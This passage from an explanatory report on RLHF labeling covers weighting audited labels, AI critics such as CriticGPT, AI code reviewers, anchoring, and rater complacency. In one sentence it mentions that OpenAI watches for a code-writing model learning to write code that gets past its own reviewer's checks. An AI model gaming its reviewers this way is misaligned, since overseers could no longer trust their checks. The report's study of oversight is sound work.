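A false alarm in the audit also counts 19 times, so if raters wrongly reject 2% of the audited outputs, those 10 mistakes add 190 nonexistent errors to the estimate. An expert should therefore check every rejection, which takes little time because there are few of them.

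The method works only if every output has some chance of selection and the company records that chance. A rule that always takes the 500 highest scores gives all other outputs a chance of zero, and no weight can correct for that. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) describes strategies that in effect flip a weighted coin to decide whether to request each label. The company could do the same, with a higher probability for suspicious outputs and a small one for the rest. Shen and colleagues mention a similar option for D-optimal design, in which the system draws pairs at random in proportion to their scores. Weighting can't correct the results when people are rewarded for finding confident errors, because nobody knows how likely a searcher was to come across a particular output.

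### Weights in training

In training, the company would multiply each label's loss by its weight before adding up the losses. Without weights, a reward model that estimates the probability of an error would learn from a queue in which 8% of outputs are wrong, so it would overestimate that probability for ordinary outputs. It would also fit the kinds of output that the screener flags at the expense of the others.

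Du and colleagues show that selection can also stop a judge's biases from cancelling out. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer answer 5 percentage points too often for contracts and 5 points too rarely for invoices. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the two biases cancel out on average. If the selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from contracts, the judge chooses the longer answer 3 points too often overall, and the reward model may learn to favour length. Weighting the labels restores the original balance, though the judge is still biased on each kind of task.

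With full weights, the 81 errors in the queue have a combined weight of 99 out of 10,000, so errors again make up about 1% of the training data by weight. Screening still helps, because the reward model learns from 81 different errors, whereas 1,000 random outputs would have provided about 10.

Large weights have a cost, because a few labels can dominate the result. A standard approximation for how many equally weighted labels would give the same precision is

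effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

| Labels in the week | Largest weight | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged, 500 audited | 19 | 552 |
| 500 flagged, 50 audited | 190 | 55 |
| 500 flagged, 500 audited, weights capped at 5 | 5 | 692 |

With only 50 audited outputs, a single error among them would raise the estimated total from 80 to 270 errors. In training, one careless rejection would count as much as 190 ordinary labels.

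Capping the weights makes the results steadier but biases them. With a cap of 5, the estimated number of errors would average about 85 instead of 100. A company can reasonably accept this bias in training, where it may want errors to count for more than their natural share. It should use the full weights when it estimates the error rate, because the cap removes most of the errors that the screener missed from the estimate.

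## AI reviewers that point people to likely errors

A *critic* is an AI model that reads an output before the rater does and comments on its possible errors. A screener can also send a suspicious output to a rater, but it doesn't explain what might be wrong. A critic might quote a contract's termination clause and point out that the summary gives the wrong notice period. The rater can then check one clause instead of the whole document. This makes careful reading less work, which matters most late in training, when reading rarely turns up an error.

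### Training a critic on inserted bugs

A critic needs errors to learn from, and a good policy makes few. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI got round this when it built CriticGPT, an early critic for computer programs:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review.
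2. They ran an existing critic on the altered program three times. Their instructions called for bugs that it missed at least once.
3. They ranked three AI critiques of the program alongside their own description of the bug.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored highly.

This is ordinary RLHF with critiques as the outputs. The inserted bug makes the critiques easier to rank, because the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on those programs did much worse.

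To review a program, the full system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of passages it comments on

A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

### What CriticGPT found

Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs with natural errors. CriticGPT also caught far more inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The comparison on inserted bugs favors CriticGPT because it had trained on bugs of the same sort.

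Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing false claims. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of contractors working alone. They often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones, which may mean they mostly checked the places it had flagged.

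McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters judged only 6% of "flawless" answers that harshly. CriticGPT may have flagged worse answers or helped people see their faults, but its critiques may also have led some people to treat minor problems as serious.

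McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did not test whether catching more errors leads to a better policy. They warn that a critic could also introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

### Code review at AI companies

AI reviewers are now routine in programming. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that reviews nearly every code change at the company, though a person still has to approve each one. A review typically costs $15–25. The share of changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this probably understates false alarms, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it.

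*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Neither company's figures measure the share of bugs caught, because nobody knows how many bugs the code contained.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, described the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, for about $3 per review. A model from five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time, so the newest reviewers may well do better than 71.9%. All the reviewers did worse on a large company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the wider project.

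Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and missed the other half. The AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed. Yang, He and colleagues therefore estimate that people and AI together would catch

50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

This sum assumes that people would still find every bug they had found on their own. If they left the search to the AI, the total would fall back to 71.9%.

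### Few false alarms or few misses

OpenAI's team weighs each possible comment by its expected value to the person who reads it:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching an error is worth $5 to the invented company, checking a comment costs 20 cents of a rater's time, and a false alarm costs another 80 cents. A comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 17% chance of being right. If catching an error is worth $500, as it easily could be for a wrong drug dose, the threshold drops to 0.2%.

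When errors are rare, even 17% is hard to reach. If the company's critic finds 80 of the 100 errors in a late week but objects to 5% of the correct outputs, 14% of its 575 objections are right. If a stricter version finds 70 errors and objects to 1% of the correct outputs, 41% of its 169 objections are right.

Trębacz and colleagues let their AI reviewer miss more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. They accept more false alarms from the automatic checks used to train code-writing models, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible.

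A critic for raters has to serve both the person who reads its comments and the training that uses the resulting labels. If the rater believes a false alarm, the label will be wrong. Because the same critic comments on every output, its mistakes may well follow a pattern that the reward model can learn.

### Evidence or a verdict

A critic can give raters its conclusion or only the material it is based on. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help from their AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. The table shows how often individual raters were right. The bottom-right figure is an estimate based on the other results.

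| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Verdicts and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Only search results with quotations reliably raised overall accuracy. Two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference, perhaps because people ignored so much of the text.

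In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters verdicts with confidence scores made them less accurate than giving them no help. A company would therefore have to keep testing its critic's design on its current raters.

In programming, good evidence can be very quick to check. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined AI reviews of proposed program repairs. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a repair, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input and the result it produced. A rater can rerun the demonstration instead of trusting the reviewer.

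A reviewer's comments can also be more useful than its verdict. In the same experiments, one model at one setting accepted 28 wrong repairs but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. A rater who saw only "approve" wouldn't learn about the defect.

### Before or after the rater's own judgement

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that people record their own decision before they see the AI's. This guards against *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small hint of anchoring. Four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

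*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested the recommended order with an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos for ten qualities on a five-point scale. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had secretly changed some AI scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to analyse.

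Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of only about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

Experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a faulty score without changing their own rating. But that may be the right response, since an expert whose first rating was sound should keep it when the AI is wrong. Recording a judgement first may therefore protect people from bad advice.

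It may also make them slow to accept good advice. All 12 experts had accepted a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and the AI flagged the mistake. On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The improvement was also smaller when the researchers used reference ratings made without the AI.

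The experiment is an easy test of vigilance because the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores, and a good critic is wrong much less often. If the critic were wrong on 1% of the company's 10,000 outputs and raters disagreed at the same rates, they would dispute 44 wrong verdicts and 990 correct ones, which would give them good reason to stop objecting.

Separate judgements have another use, which is to estimate how many errors both the rater and the critic missed. Suppose raters catch 60 errors, the critic catches 80, and 48 are the same. If the two work independently, then

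total errors = 60 × 80 / 48 = 100

They found 92 different errors between them, so eight remain. But if both tend to catch the same easy errors and 55 overlap, the formula gives a total of 87 when there are still 100. The company would think that two errors had got through instead of 15.

A rater who judges the output before seeing the critic's comments has to read all of it, so the critic saves no time. The company could require raters to judge first on a random tenth of the queue and let them see the comments immediately on the rest.

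### The errors that the critic misses

A critic that is usually right invites the same complacency as any other reliable machine. How much this matters depends on whether raters keep looking for errors where the critic reports none. The share of errors that they catch together is

(share the critic finds × share of those findings that raters accept) + (share the critic misses × raters' hit rate on those)

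Suppose raters working alone catch 60 of the company's 100 late errors, and that they accept 90% of the critic's correct objections.

| | Raters still catch 60% of what the critic misses | Raters catch only 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic finds 50 errors | 75 caught | 50 caught |
| Critic finds 80 errors | 84 caught | 74 caught |

With the weaker critic, raters who stop searching catch fewer errors than raters with no critic. With the stronger one, raters catch more errors overall even if they stop searching, which could hide the problem. Of the 20 errors that the stronger critic misses, 18 would enter the training data as good work, compared with eight if raters had worked alone. Repeated training would then remove the errors that the critic finds and leave the others.

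Experiments provide little evidence that assistance helps people find what the AI missed. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions where an AI model was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when they were wrong. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning became clearly worse at spotting its mistakes.

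In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says OpenAI has begun to see people treat a clean AI review as proof that code is safe. Checking an AI reviewer's comments can also be hard. She sometimes thought a comment was wrong and took an hour to discover that it was right.

The company could measure the effect on its own raters by planting errors that its critic is known to miss. Half of the raters would see the critic's comments and half would not. With 200 planted errors in each half, the company could just detect a fall in the hit rate of about ten percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the AI's own output too, and giving people a break or retraining when they miss the planted errors.

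### Faults that critic and policy share

A critic built from the same model as the policy may misunderstand the same things. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which Claude reviewed programs written by a model from its own family. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. In one program that used the wrong interpolation method, all five reviews questioned an assumption about sorting and declared the program correct.

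OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer use the same underlying model. 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes are followed by a change to the code, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues think these rates are close enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on AI-written code, but they watch for signs that the model has learned to write code that gets past its own checks.

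Using different models helps catch some errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while together the systems caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up across systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A contract summary that leaves out a clause has the same kind of fault.

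People seem to notice omissions more often than AI reviewers do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments but 5.4% of AI comments. Three AI reviewers together raised 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised, though this figure excludes valid concerns that only the AI reviewers raised.

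AI reviewers also check material that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed reviews of published papers were impressed that AI reviewers had read the underlying code and found errors in it. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), the best AI reviewer in that study beat the top-rated human reviewer on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, by 60.0% to 48.2%. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also resembled one another much more than human reviews did, so a second AI reviewer may add less than a person would.

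### Letting the AI label alone

If raters nearly always follow the critic, the company pays for human judgements that add little to the critic's own. It could instead let the AI label most outputs by itself and use people for audits.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' results suggest that relying on the AI alone will often reduce accuracy only slightly. They compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. Sending each question to people or the AI, whichever seemed more reliable, raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect selection could have reached about 78%, but the researchers could not identify those questions from the AI's confidence.

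Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI judge rate everything while people rate a sample. In the simplest version, with a random sample,

corrected average = average AI rating + average difference between human and AI ratings in the sample

If the AI's average rating is 8.4 out of 10 and people's ratings in the sample average 0.3 lower than the AI's, the corrected average is 8.1. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output where the AI's ratings predict people's ratings poorly.

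This corrects an average but not the individual labels that the policy trains on, which the critic's false alarms can also make wrong. With the less strict critic, the company could have people check all 575 objections, which would take about ten hours at a minute each, and accept the other labels without review. It would still need to audit outputs that the critic approved. The auditors should record their own verdict before seeing the critic's label or comments, or they may overlook errors that the critic missed.
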